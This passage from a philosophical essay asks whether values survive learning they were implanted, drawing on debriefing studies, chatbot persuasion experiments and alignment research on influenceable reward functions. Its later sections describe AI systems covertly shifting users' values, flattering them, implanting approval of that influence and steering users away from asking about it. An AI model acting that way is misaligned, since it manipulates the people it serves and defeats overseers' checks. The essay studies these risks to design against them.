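Some students then got no debriefing, and some got a typical one, which told them that some of the information was false. The rest got a fuller one that also explained how memory errors happen and identified the camera as a false detail. The table shows how many of the students who had first accepted a false detail still reported it about a week later.

| False detail | No debriefing | Typical debriefing | Fuller debriefing |
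|---|---|---|---|
| Red jacket (never named as false) | 77% | 78% | 74% |
| Stolen camera (named only in the fuller debriefing) | 76% | 65% | 18% |

Learning that some of the information was false made little difference, and even the fuller debriefing helped only with the detail that the researchers had named. So an attitude may survive because the person doesn't know which one to correct. With the psychologists' file, Sally would not have this problem. Someone who learns only that an employer or an advertiser has been influencing her somehow is more like the students who kept remembering a red jacket.

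Participants may also disbelieve the debriefing. Greenspan and Loftus note that people who have just learned of one deception may suspect that the debriefing is another. An attitude that persists because the person doesn't believe the debriefing hasn't survived disclosure, since disclosure requires her to believe what she hears.

People who believe the debriefing often keep part of the attitude. In an experiment that Greenspan and Loftus describe, interviewers led adults to remember a childhood hot air balloon ride that never happened. After the debriefing, over half of those who had formed the memory retracted it. Another 38% stopped believing in the ride but still seemed to remember it. One participant accepted his father's word that it never happened but added, "I really still have images of the balloon."

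*Unringing the bell*, another study of implanted memories, also found that false beliefs faded faster than false memories. Belief in the false event fell from 52% of participants to 6.8% immediately after the debriefing, and was 8% three days later. False memories were rarer, and fell from 13.8% to 11% and then to 6%. In *Debriefing works*, which followed people for a week after a fake news experiment, people no longer believed most of the false memories that lasted.

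Moods induced by false information can also persist after people learn the truth. In experiments for a dissertation on the limits of debriefing, Stefanie Miketta gave people false negative feedback. They felt worse and more readily saw hostility in others, and these effects lasted a day or longer despite debriefing.

In Mele's thin sense, valuing something means wanting it and believing it is good. If wants behave like moods and mental images, learning what the dean did could quickly weaken Beth's belief that long hours are worthwhile but leave her as eager as ever to work them. This is a guess, because none of these experiments measured wants.

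### Defending the opposite answer

In *Lifting the Veil of Morality* (2012), Hall, Johansson and Strandberg tested attitudes closer to values. They gave 160 people in Sweden a paper survey that asked how far they agreed with various moral statements. When the participants turned the pages, a slip of paper came away, which reversed the meaning of two statements but left the ratings in place. Someone who had agreed that the government should be forbidden to monitor people's email now seemed to have agreed that it should be permitted to. The researchers then asked the participants to explain their answers.

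Most participants (69%) missed at least one of the two reversals, and many argued coherently for the opposite of what they had said a few minutes earlier. Psychologists call this failure to notice choice blindness. The researchers revealed the trick at the end, but they were studying whether people would notice the reversals or defend the reversed answers, not what people would think once they knew.

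Strandberg and colleagues later tested whether such reversals last, in *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* (2018). They secretly altered people's answers to political questions in two experiments, with 140 and 232 participants. In the first, participants corrected only about half of the alterations. When they rated the same issues again a week later, their attitudes had moved toward the altered answers, and the shift was considerably larger in those who had been asked to give arguments for the answers. This fits the idea that explaining a new attitude helps it persist. But the study measured how long an attitude lasts in people who take it for their own, so we can infer little from it about what they would do with the attitude after learning how they got it.

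One could object that these people had no firm views to begin with, and this is probably partly true. Few of us have a settled position on email surveillance, and nobody would expect the same trick to make Sally want to kill George. The false information is also unusual because it leads the participant to think that she already holds the view. Revealing the trick takes away her original ground for defending that view, but not the arguments she has since thought of, some of which may be sound. Researchers could learn a lot by explaining the trick, waiting a week, and asking her which side she is on.

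### Mr. B. and Johnny Cash

*A case of musical preference for Johnny Cash following deep brain stimulation* (Mantione, Figee and Denys, 2014) describes the best-documented case of a new liking with a known cause in the brain. Mr. B., a Dutch patient, had suffered from obsessive-compulsive disorder for 46 years, and neither drugs nor therapy had helped enough. In 2006, surgeons implanted electrodes in his nucleus accumbens, a part of the brain involved in reward. Over the following months, his score on a standard symptom scale fell from 33 (extremely severe) to 8 (mild). He felt calm and confident and began to call himself "Mr. B. II."

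He had never cared much about music. For decades he had listened to the Beatles, Dutch-language songs and above all the Rolling Stones. About six months after the operation, he happened to hear Johnny Cash's "Ring of Fire" on the radio, and it moved him deeply. He bought all of Cash's CDs and DVDs and played almost nothing else for years without tiring of it. While listening, he walked back and forth and felt like the hero of a film.

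When the stimulators ran down or were accidentally switched off, he ignored Johnny Cash and played his old favorites again, as he had for 40 years. Mantione and colleagues take this to suggest that the stimulation directly caused the new taste. They also consider that it may have worked indirectly, by giving him a self-confidence that suited the songs. They reject the idea that Cash was a new obsession, because the patient enjoyed listening and didn't become uncomfortable when he couldn't.

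Mr. B.'s love of Johnny Cash isn't an implanted value in the relevant sense, because he agreed to the operation and no one was trying to change his taste in music. There was also no moment of disclosure, since he knew about the electrodes all along and remarked that Johnny Cash seemed to go together with the stimulation. So a person can know that a device in his brain is sustaining his love of some music and still love it just as much.

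The return of his old taste when the stimulators stopped is harder to interpret. It came back without help, but that does not show it was the real one. He had spent decades forming habits around the Rolling Stones, and we would expect old habits to return whether or not they were more truly his. Each taste seems to have felt natural to him while he had it. A structural theorist could say that each was his own at the time, but it is odd to say that of a devotion that ended when a battery ran out.

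Patients in related studies disagree about whether such changes are their own. Schüpbach and colleagues (2006) interviewed people with Parkinson's disease whose symptoms had greatly improved with stimulation of a different brain area, and some said they no longer felt like themselves. De Haan and colleagues (2017), in *Becoming more oneself?*, interviewed 18 patients who, like Mr. B., received stimulation for obsessive-compulsive disorder, and some felt they had become more themselves.

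These patients knew about the stimulation before their feelings changed, so knowing the cause of a change doesn't determine how a person will regard it. Whether she likes the result may matter more. Someone who gets relief from a dreadful illness has good reason to welcome the changes that come with it, and people tend to see improvements as expressions of the true self.

### Chatbots

In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) used AI chatbots to change people's opinions, then told them what had happened. They asked people to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and discuss it with a chatbot. In the first experiment, 1,092 people talked to a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o from which the researchers had removed nearly all safeguards. When it argued for the theory, their belief in it rose by an average of 13.6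 points on a scale from 0 to 100.

The researchers then told these participants that the chatbot had misled them, and a second chatbot rebutted its false claims. Belief fell by 19.2 points, to almost 6 points below where it had started. The ordinary version of GPT-4o produced a similar rise and fall in the second experiment.

This looks like a more than complete recovery, but the second conversation was itself an argument against the theory. Among participants whose chatbot had argued against the theory from the start, belief fell by 12.1 points. The misled group ended up only about half that far below its starting point, so the rebuttal may have hidden a remaining effect of the first conversation. The conversations differed in other ways, so this comparison is only suggestive. Because people learned of the deception and heard the rebuttal at the same time, we can't tell what effect either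 would have had alone.

Conspiracy theories are also claims of fact, which evidence can refute. Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, tried to change moral judgments instead. Fifty-three people in Hong Kong rated how immoral various acts were from 1 to 9. In one example, a manager promoted a relative who does her job badly. Participants discussed four of the acts with a chatbot for five minutes each. It had secret instructions to make them more lenient if their rating was above 5 and stricter if it was below. For four other acts, they instead chatted about neutral topics, such as whether they preferred cats or dogs.

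When the chatbot urged leniency, the average rating fell from 7.48 to 6.98 right after the conversation, and was 6.81 when 47 of the participants rated the acts again 14 to 16 days later. When it urged strictness, which it did with only some participants, the average rose from 3.19 to 4.44 and was 4.67 at the follow-up. Ratings of acts the participants hadn't discussed showed no reliable change overall.

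The immediate effect is fairly convincing, but the lasting one is less certain. The chatbot always pushed participants toward the middle of the scale, and extreme ratings tend to drift there anyway when people rate the same thing again. Two weeks later, participants had also lowered their ratings of undiscussed acts that they had first rated above 5. Some of the leniency that seemed to last may therefore be drift.

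Teng and colleagues do not report telling anyone about the chatbot's aim before the follow-up, so the experiment shows that the attitudes persist when people haven't been told. They infer that participants were unaware of the influence because participants rated the persuasive chatbot as no less likable and no more convincing than the neutral one. But people can notice that someone is trying to persuade them and still like that person.

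The chatbot may not have bypassed anyone's judgment, either. It asked questions and raised considerations, such as the pressure a wrongdoer was under, which participants could weigh for themselves. This is closer to what the dean's team does in Taylor's version of Beth's case, where they steer her through a year of careful thought, than to the psychologists' operation on Sally.

Covert persuasion had much less effect in a longer experiment on a political opinion. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. One group spent eight weeks with a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. The second had an ordinary chatbot, and the third had an ordinary chatbot followed by one openly persuasive conversation. The covert chatbot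 moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, and the single open conversation moved it by 21.

Part of this difference may be due to how often people happened to discuss economic policy with their chatbot. Velez and colleagues compared hidden with open persuasion, so neither figure measures how much of an opinion remained after people learned about a covert campaign. Still, the bigger change came from arguments that people could recognize as arguments. Open persuasion can be very effective. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* that AI was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising money for charity. If someone changes her mind after hearing such arguments and thinking them over, she has no implanted value to discover.

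Other researchers have told people about the persuasion in advance. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), before the conversation, some participants saw a card that revealed the chatbot's persuasive aim and exact instructions. The card reduced persuasion on all 60 political issues in the study, whereas a label had little effect. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) found in two studies, with 3,208 people in total, that even a general warning gave some protection. But in an experiment by Williams-Ceci and colleagues, cited by Teng and colleagues, biased AI writing assistants shifted people's attitudes even after a warning about the bias.

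Someone who is warned can resist an attitude before she has it, but Sally and Beth learn the truth only after they have the value. Greenspan and Loftus report that warnings about misinformation generally work better before people encounter it than afterwards, so a warning's success doesn't show that disclosure would undo the same influence later.

### Regret and the feeling of ownership

Outside experiments, people sometimes discover a chatbot's influence for themselves. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used automated tools to search 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, for ones that could distort a user's beliefs about reality, lead her to make value judgments that weren't authentically hers, or lead her to act against her own values. Severe risks of this kind were rare. The most common, distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one in 1,000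 conversations.

Some users regretted sending personal messages that Claude had drafted for them, saying things such as "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition." No researcher had told them anything, and because the analysis covered single conversations, it couldn't show how they felt a month later.

These users disowned messages that they could see weren't like them, because they still had the values the messages failed to express. A user whose values had changed along with her messages might regret nothing, so looking for regret will tend to miss the people a chatbot has changed most. Sharma and colleagues also found that users gave a thumbs-up more often to conversations with a moderate or severe risk than to conversations in general.

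People can also feel that a conclusion is their own when someone else has largely settled it. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin asked 50 experts in data analysis to study a dataset with an AI agent's help and recommend a policy. At four points in the analysis, the experts had to choose between two defensible methods. Without their knowledge, a coin toss had determined which one the agent would favor. They followed the agent 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

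More than half of them nevertheless rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When they had to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's points, but only 15% mentioned the agent. They may have been right to follow the agent, since both methods were defensible and the agent argued honestly. But the fact that an expert calls the recommendation her own is poor evidence that her judgment produced it.

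### Inertia or ownership

Suppose that Beth reads the dean's correspondence with the brainwashers, believes it, and still loves philosophy a month later. By itself, that is weak evidence that the love is hers, because attitudes persist for many reasons other than endorsement. In a 1975 study, students kept their opinions of strangers' abilities after learning that the scores behind those opinions were random, and nobody would say that the students had made the opinions part of themselves.

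A fuller explanation can rule out some of these reasons. If Beth understands exactly what the brainwashers changed and how such changes tend to last, she isn't keeping the value because she missed something that process debriefing would correct. But she might still be unable to get rid of it, like Mele's addiction specialist, Alice, who understands everything about her craving for heroin and still has it. So we also need to know whether Beth wants to keep the value, and whether she could lose it if she didn't.

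Beth's ability to defend the value is weaker evidence that it is hers than one might expect. People in the choice blindness experiments argued sincerely for views they had rejected minutes before, and the data analysts defended their choices in the agent's words. Beth's defense would be stronger evidence if her reasons met Taylor's condition and appealed to standards that the brainwashers had left alone. Even then, a historical theorist like Mele could reply that she is making the value hers, which doesn't show that it was hers on the first night.

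If Beth loses the value when she learns it was implanted, that also doesn't show it was never hers. The participants who gave up their conspiracy theories had also just heard a rebuttal, and may have dropped the belief because the arguments against it were better. Other participants may say what they think the researcher wants to hear. And Beth's disgust at the dean could destroy an enthusiasm she would have been glad to keep.

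In a better experiment, researchers would give people a harmless new liking, with their general consent to some undisclosed change, and then tell them what had been done. The researchers would offer them an easy way to undo the change and check on them months later. They could make the same offer to people who had come to like the same thing in the ordinary way. If both groups kept the liking equally often and for similar reasons, that would be good evidence that its origin no longer mattered to them. On Christman's later view, it would also be good evidence of ownership, provided nothing had distorted their thinking. Mr. B. came closest to facing such a choice, but switching off the stimulators to end his love of Johnny Cash would also have ended the treatment for his illness.

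## AI systems that can change what their users value

Beth's dean had to hire brainwashers to change her values, but an AI system could change its user's values without anyone planning it, because it can satisfy people's preferences either by changing the world to suit them or by changing the preferences to suit the world. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes Alice, who has health problems and asks her AI assistant to help her eat better and to refuse if she ever asks for unhealthy food. Some time later, she tells it to forget all that and help her order fast food, and it isn't clear whether the assistant should follow her earlier request or her later one.

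In their second, more troubling version of the story, developers have trained the assistant to maximize Alice's future satisfaction. In training, it learned that soothing her worries about her health works better than constantly encouraging her to eat well, so it soothes them. She ends up eating badly and is truly satisfied, though the Alice who first asked for help might have been horrified.

Nobody set out to change Alice, just as nobody set out to change Natalie, whose values changed in a storm. But when one approach fails, training adjusts the assistant until another works, and nothing similar happens with a storm. Accounts based on bypassing raise the same questions about Alice as about Beth, but applying accounts based on a manipulator's intentions first requires deciding whether a trained system has any.

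### Which Alice to serve

On the structural view, the assistant should follow whichever preference Alice currently endorses. Last year she endorsed eating healthy food, and today she endorses eating fast food. The assistant always has a clear instruction, but ownership gives it no reason to avoid changing her preference, because each preference is hers while she endorses it.

A historical theorist would ask how the assistant soothed Alice. If it showed her good evidence that her diet mattered less than she feared, she changed her own mind. If it wore down her concern without giving her anything to assess, her new indifference may not be hers, and the assistant should perhaps keep serving the old concern. Mele's four conditions don't help much here because they cover sudden, radical reversals, and Alice changed gradually. It is more useful to ask, as Haji and Cuypers do, whether standards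 she already had produced or permitted the change.

Christman would have someone tell Alice what the assistant learned in training and see whether she feels alienated from her new attitude. Wolf's account is about responsibility, but it suggests that the assistant should serve Alice's health because health is worth caring about. That leaves the developers to decide what is good for their users. Pereboom's scepticism gives no reason to favor Alice's old preferences or her new ones, since causes beyond her control produced both.

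### Scoring a change of values

Engineers have to answer this question, because they must give the system something to maximize. The usual model is a Markov decision process. The world is in some state, the system acts, the state changes with certain probabilities, and a fixed reward function scores each step. The system looks for the policy (a rule for choosing actions) with the highest expected total reward.

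Carroll and colleagues let the scoring change too. At each step t, the person has a cognitive state θₜ, which includes her preferences, beliefs and emotions, and each cognitive state has its own reward function. The system's actions can alter θ as well as the rest of the world. The same event can then have several scores, and the designer has to choose which to add up. Two of the options are:

- real-time reward: R<sub>θ₀</sub>(step 0) + R<sub>θ₁</sub>(step 1) + …
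- initial reward: R<sub>θ₀</sub>(step 0) + R<sub>θ₀</sub>(step 1) + …

Suppose an AI assistant plans Beth's evenings for two months, taking the place of the dean's brainwashers. If it leaves her values alone, each month is worth 6 to her. It could instead spend the first month covertly giving her a love of working long hours on philosophy. That month would be worth only 5, because she would miss some of her usual pleasures. She would then spend the second month on manuscripts, and that month would be worth 10 by her new values but 2 by her old ones.

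If each month is scored by the values Beth holds in that month, influencing her scores 15 and not influencing her scores 12. If both months are scored by her original values, influencing her scores 7 and not influencing her still scores 12. A third method is to tell her at the end what the assistant did and score both months by the values she keeps. Influencing her then scores 15 if she still loves philosophy after being told, and 7 if she returns to her original values.

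The table applies all eight of Carroll and colleagues' rules to Beth, with the disclosure rule added at the bottom. The results assume that the first month scores the same under both sets of values, and that Beth's values would not have changed without the assistant.

| Rule | What does the scoring | With influence | Without | Nearest position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Her values in each month | 15 | 12 | Structural view |
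| Final reward | The values she ends up with | 15 | 12 | Trusting her later approval |
| Initial reward | The values she started with | 7 | 12 | The earlier self's claim |
| Natural shifts reward | The values she would have had without the assistant | 7 | 12 | Historical view |
| Constrained real-time reward | Her values in each month, with a ban on altering them | Not allowed | 12 | Historical view, applied strictly |
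| Myopic reward | Her present values, looking one month ahead | 5 | 6 | None |
| Privileged reward | Values the designer considers correct | Depends on the designer | Depends on the designer | Wolf's view |
| ParetoUD | Every set of values she could have, each with a veto | Fails by her old values | 12 | Pettigrew's group of selves, with vetoes instead of an average |
| Disclosure rule | The values she keeps once told | 15 or 7 | 12 | Christman's test |

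These rules match the philosophical views only loosely. Frankfurt counts only desires that Beth wants to be moved by, whereas a real system may count clicks. Mele and De Marco would also find the two rules closest to the historical view much too crude, because those rules treat any change the assistant caused as suspect, even if the assistant caused it by telling Beth something true and letting her think.

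Carroll and colleagues find a problem with every rule they compare. Real-time reward gets worse as the system looks further ahead. In Beth's case, each extra month of philosophy adds 10 instead of 6, so even if the first month had scored −50, influence would be ahead after fifteen more months. They prove this more generally for a simple case in which the system can change a person's values only once and can't change them back. If the person's long-run average can be higher after the change than without it, real-time reward favors the change over a long enough period. Looking only one month ahead protects Beth only by luck, since myopic reward would favor influence if the first month were worth 7. Clickbait works this way, because people enjoy it at first and later lose trust in whatever keeps recommending it.

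Initial reward can entrench a bad starting point, even though it looks safer. In another of Carroll and colleagues' examples, a system can turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist. If Bob already is one when the developers learn his preferences, initial reward favors keeping him that way, and if he later gives up his conspiracy theories, it favors converting him again. Initial reward can even favor changing someone's values, as with Derek, whose greatest ambition is to be a poet but who would hate the life once he had it. By his original values, the assistant should push him into poetry and keep him there, however miserable he becomes.

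Carroll and colleagues' own proposal, ParetoUD, allows a policy only if it is at least as good as the system doing nothing, according to every set of values the person could come to have. If several policies pass, the system must choose one that can't be made better according to some of those values without becoming worse according to others. This protects Beth, but they admit that doing nothing is often the only policy that passes.

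They also point out that the mathematics can't determine which influence is legitimate, because changing the story while keeping the numbers the same can reverse our judgment. Suppose that Beth's old values were those of a compulsive gambler and that the assistant got her interested in philosophy instead. The scores could be the same, but most of us would call the influence help. Mele and Wolf could both have predicted this, since Mele would ask how the assistant changed her and Wolf would ask whether it changed her for the better, and the model doesn't directly represent either. It also doesn't directly represent what Beth thinks about being changed, which is a large part of what she would be reacting to if someone told her.

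According to Carroll and colleagues, existing systems already follow rules similar to some of these. Recommender systems trained to maximize clicks over time come close to real-time reward. Developers often train chatbots on people's ratings of finished answers, which is closer to final reward because raters judge an answer after it has affected them. Carroll and colleagues suggest that this may help explain why chatbots flatter people.

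### The trouble with forbidding manipulation

Armstrong (2017), in *New circumstances, new values?*, explains why a simple rule that lets AI systems talk to people but forbids brainwashing might not work. Most people object to brainwashing, and hardly anyone objects to a pleasant ten-minute conversation with someone who disagrees with them. But a capable enough AI might be able to rewrite a person's goals in such a conversation. No human can do that to most people, although people's goals can sometimes change that quickly when they fall in love.

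The conversations in the experiments so far have had much smaller effects, but Armstrong's point is about how much our approval of conversations should count. We approve of them partly because we assume ten minutes of talk can't undo a lifetime of kindness. If that assumption is wrong, someone who agrees to a chat hasn't agreed to how it changes her.

AI systems that change what their users value also pose a problem for theories that rely on whether a person's judgment was bypassed. The psychologists operated on Sally while she slept, so they plainly bypassed her judgment. Suppose instead that a system picks, from millions of true remarks, the few dozen that will lead her to want George dead. She hears each one, thinks about it and accepts it. The nearest case in the earlier literature is Taylor's version of Beth, whom the dean's team steers through a year of careful thought. A system that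 could do this in an evening would make it much harder to say where persuasion ends.

In *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argues that people have no coherent way of distinguishing manipulation from other influence. He thinks we picture a person's will as the uncaused starting point of her actions. When Bob lies to you about what a button does and you press it, we trace the press back to Bob's will instead of yours and say that he manipulated you. But everything a person wants has earlier causes, so there is no such starting point. He adds that we tend to call influence "counsel" when we like it and "manipulation" when we don't.

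Like Pereboom, Byrnes starts from the fact that our choices have causes we don't control, but he is worried about engineering. The better a system can predict people, the less use it will have for the idea of an uncaused will, and a rule against manipulation that depends on that idea may stop constraining it. One replacement he considers is to penalize any difference between what a person wants and what she would have wanted if the system had done nothing, but this would also penalize telling her plain facts that change what she wants. Another is to make the system indifferent to what she ends up wanting. Byrnes finds this more attractive but doubts that an indifferent system could explain anything new and difficult, because a good teacher cares whether the student understands, and what people understand affects what they want. He also considers training systems to copy human judgments about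 which influence is acceptable, but fears that a system with strong aims of its own would slowly shift those judgments.

Byrnes is probably right that many people picture manipulation as acting on an uncaused will, but it doesn't follow that the concept requires one. Compatibilists have spent decades trying to distinguish manipulated people from others without that assumption. A commenter on Byrnes's post makes a similar point about deception, which we can describe as giving someone false beliefs that lead her to serve your preferences instead of her own. Bypassing doesn't require an uncaused will either. Byrnes's argument does, however, give us reason to doubt that we can define manipulation exactly enough to build the definition into a machine. Mele and De Marco leave many intermediate cases unsettled, which does little harm in a philosophical theory, but a system that gains from influencing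 people will tend to do so in ways that fall among those cases.

Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, defines manipulation without requiring free will or intentions. Influence is manipulative if it aims to be effective and its form isn't explained by the aim of revealing reasons to the person. We can apply this to a machine by asking what its outputs are for. Alice's assistant soothes her because soothing raises satisfaction, not because her worries are groundless, so it manipulates her even if it never lies. The few dozen true remarks also count as manipulation, since the system picked them for where they would lead Sally. The definition is harder to apply to a system trained both to inform people and to keep them as customers, because both aims may explain the same sentence.

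Klenk also argues, against a popular view, that manipulation doesn't have to be hidden. An estate agent who fills a house with the smell of fresh cookies may be manipulating visitors even if they know why the smell is there. If manipulation had to be hidden, exposing it would end it, and responsibility for preventing it would shift to the victims. On this view, a company couldn't make Alice's assistant acceptable just by publishing how it works.

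### Surviving questions, and limits on change

Perhaps the important thing about Sally's conversation is what the system left out. Koralus (2025), in *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents*, proposes that a changed view is still your own if the change helps you toward judgments that would survive an appropriate range of further questions, no matter who asks them. Suppose you think knowledge is justified true belief. Someone asks whether you know it is noon if you read the time from a stopped watch that happens to be right. Most people say no and change their view, and the new view is theirs even though the question came from someone else.

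Koralus contrasts this with a food delivery app that shows the most popular dish to a hungry customer in a hurry. She orders it because she is afraid of missing out, a reason she wouldn't stand by if she stopped to think. The app hasn't lied to her or removed any options, but it has led her to a choice she would give up if she were asked a few questions about it.

Koralus's model for a good AI system is a philosophy tutor, who makes sure that students face the main questions about a subject and doesn't mind if they reach different conclusions. He admits that a sophist can ask questions too, so the system must itself aim at the truth. Because people can't consider every question, he would let communities of inquirers work out which ones matter in each area and let users choose which communities to draw on. He wants users to own and control their systems, with strict privacy and a competitive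 market, so that no central body decides what everyone gets asked.

This test is a better answer to Armstrong than a ban on brainwashing, because it applies to ordinary conversation. Sally's wish to kill George fails the test if she would drop it after hearing the remarks the system withheld. The test also treats disclosure as only one question among many. Alice should be able to ask whether her diet is safe, as well as why her assistant kept telling her it was. But the test works best for judgments that further questions can overturn. Someone who values killing for its own sake might answer every question consistently and keep the value, as Chuck presumably would.

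Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, start from the idea that AI systems will inevitably affect what people value, so designers should limit how they do it. They propose five constraints:

- Inner coherence: the system shouldn't set a person's immediate wants, practical goals, identity and values against one another.
- Reflective endorsement: looking back from the end of the period, she shouldn't wish that things had gone differently.
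- Bounded influence: her preferences shouldn't move too far or too fast from where they would have been under some baseline.
- Epistemic integrity: the factual beliefs behind her preferences shouldn't become less accurate.
- Empowerment under uncertainty: when the system is unsure what she wants, it should keep her options open.

Under the third constraint, the designer measures at each step the distance between the user's expected preferences under the system's policy and under the baseline. No single distance may exceed a fixed maximum, and the sum over the whole period may not exceed a fixed total. The baseline can be something other than the absence of the system, and for an educational program Kanwal and Tran suggest a human tutor.

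They criticize ParetoUD because inaction always satisfies it, and they expect it to lead to inaction in most real situations. This slightly overstates the problem, since ParetoUD does choose a better option than inaction when that option is acceptable under every set of values. But their own proposal is more practical, because it lets a system do some good that one of the person's possible selves would have rejected.

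Kanwal and Tran's constraints are stronger together than separately. Reflective endorsement would let the assistant implant a love of philosophy in Beth, because she judges the two months by the values she has at the end. Epistemic integrity wouldn't stop it either if the assistant told her nothing false. Bounded influence might, but it measures only how much her values have changed. Turning Sally cruel and turning Chuck kind could be equally large changes, so a limit low enough to protect Sally would also stop a system from helping Chuck. They accept that someone still has to decide which changes count as improvements.

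### Implanting the approval too

The disclosure rule leaves that decision to the person, but a system that can implant a value may also be able to implant approval of the implantation. People who approve, by their own standards, of having had their values implanted were already a problem for Christman's test. AI makes this problem worse, because a system trained by the disclosure rule would have an incentive to produce such people. The dean had no such incentive, since he never meant to tell Beth anything.

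The two-month example shows how the incentive works. Let p be the probability that Beth's new love of philosophy survives disclosure. The expected score for influencing her is

15p + 7(1 − p) = 7 + 8p,

which is more than 12 whenever p is above 0.625. So the system can raise its score by raising p. It could do that by interesting her in something that she would still care about after an honest look at how it happened. It could also make her someone who doesn't mind being changed, or who is too attached to the assistant to think badly of it. The score is the same in every case, and the system will tend toward whichever method is easiest.

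If the system also writes the disclosure, it can choose the wording and timing that Beth will find most reassuring. Commenters on Byrnes's post discuss a system that must answer honestly when its user asks whether it is manipulating her. One of them worries that it would steer her away from asking, or arrange for someone else to ask instead.

This objection defeats the disclosure rule as a target for a system to maximize. It is weaker if developers use disclosure only as a check on a sample of users and keep the results out of training, because training then doesn't directly reward the system for producing approval. But if developers keep only the versions that pass, they may gradually select for systems whose users approve of everything.

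### Records, outsiders and advance warning

Beth could record her values before she starts using the assistant, including how she is willing to change. She might write that she would be glad to grow fonder of philosophy but not to lose interest in her friends. As long as the assistant can't edit the file, the record will stay the same even if her values change. The record is most useful when a change is large and recent. If she updates it every year, she may accept each year's small change, so it would be wise to keep the oldest version as well.

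But Bob's record might describe a conspiracy theorist, and nobody should hold him to it forever. When a person's values conflict with their record, it therefore seems better to investigate than to automatically change them back. *Legitimate Deliberation*, a post by Abram Demski, notes that our future selves often know more than we do, but we don't defer to them about everything, and we discount opinions formed while drunk, exhausted or dreaming. A record could also list conditions like these. Beth, for example, could say in advance that she would distrust her own later approval if she had spent months talking to hardly anyone but the assistant.

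Outside judges could help too. Beth's friends can compare her with the woman they knew, using standards the assistant hasn't altered. But if they all use the same assistant, their agreement is no more reassuring than agreement among people brainwashed by the same dictator, so Koralus's competing systems would be valuable here. He also points out that personalized influence is hard for a community to notice, because no two people experience the same thing. Unfortunately, the strict privacy he recommends would make it even harder, since an outsider can't judge what the assistant did to Beth without seeing some of what it said to her.

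The best reply may come from another commenter on Byrnes's post, who suggests telling the system to report anything it plans to do that its user might consider manipulative, so that she can forbid it first. She would then be judging by her old standards, with no implanted approval to distort her answer. Byrnes agrees that the judgment should ideally come beforehand, because a brainwashed person will be happy about it in hindsight. But this requires a system that predicts its own effects and reports them honestly, and Beth may not understand what she is agreeing to. People who hire a coach or therapist sometimes feel manipulated afterwards, even though they consented at the start.

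Recording users' earlier values and getting their consent in advance don't help much with a child who has talked to an AI system since before she could read. She has no earlier adult values to record, and she can't usefully consent. Haji and Cuypers's view of upbringing suggests judging the system by whether she grows into an adult who can assess what it taught her. She would also have to be able to decide that she no longer wants its advice.
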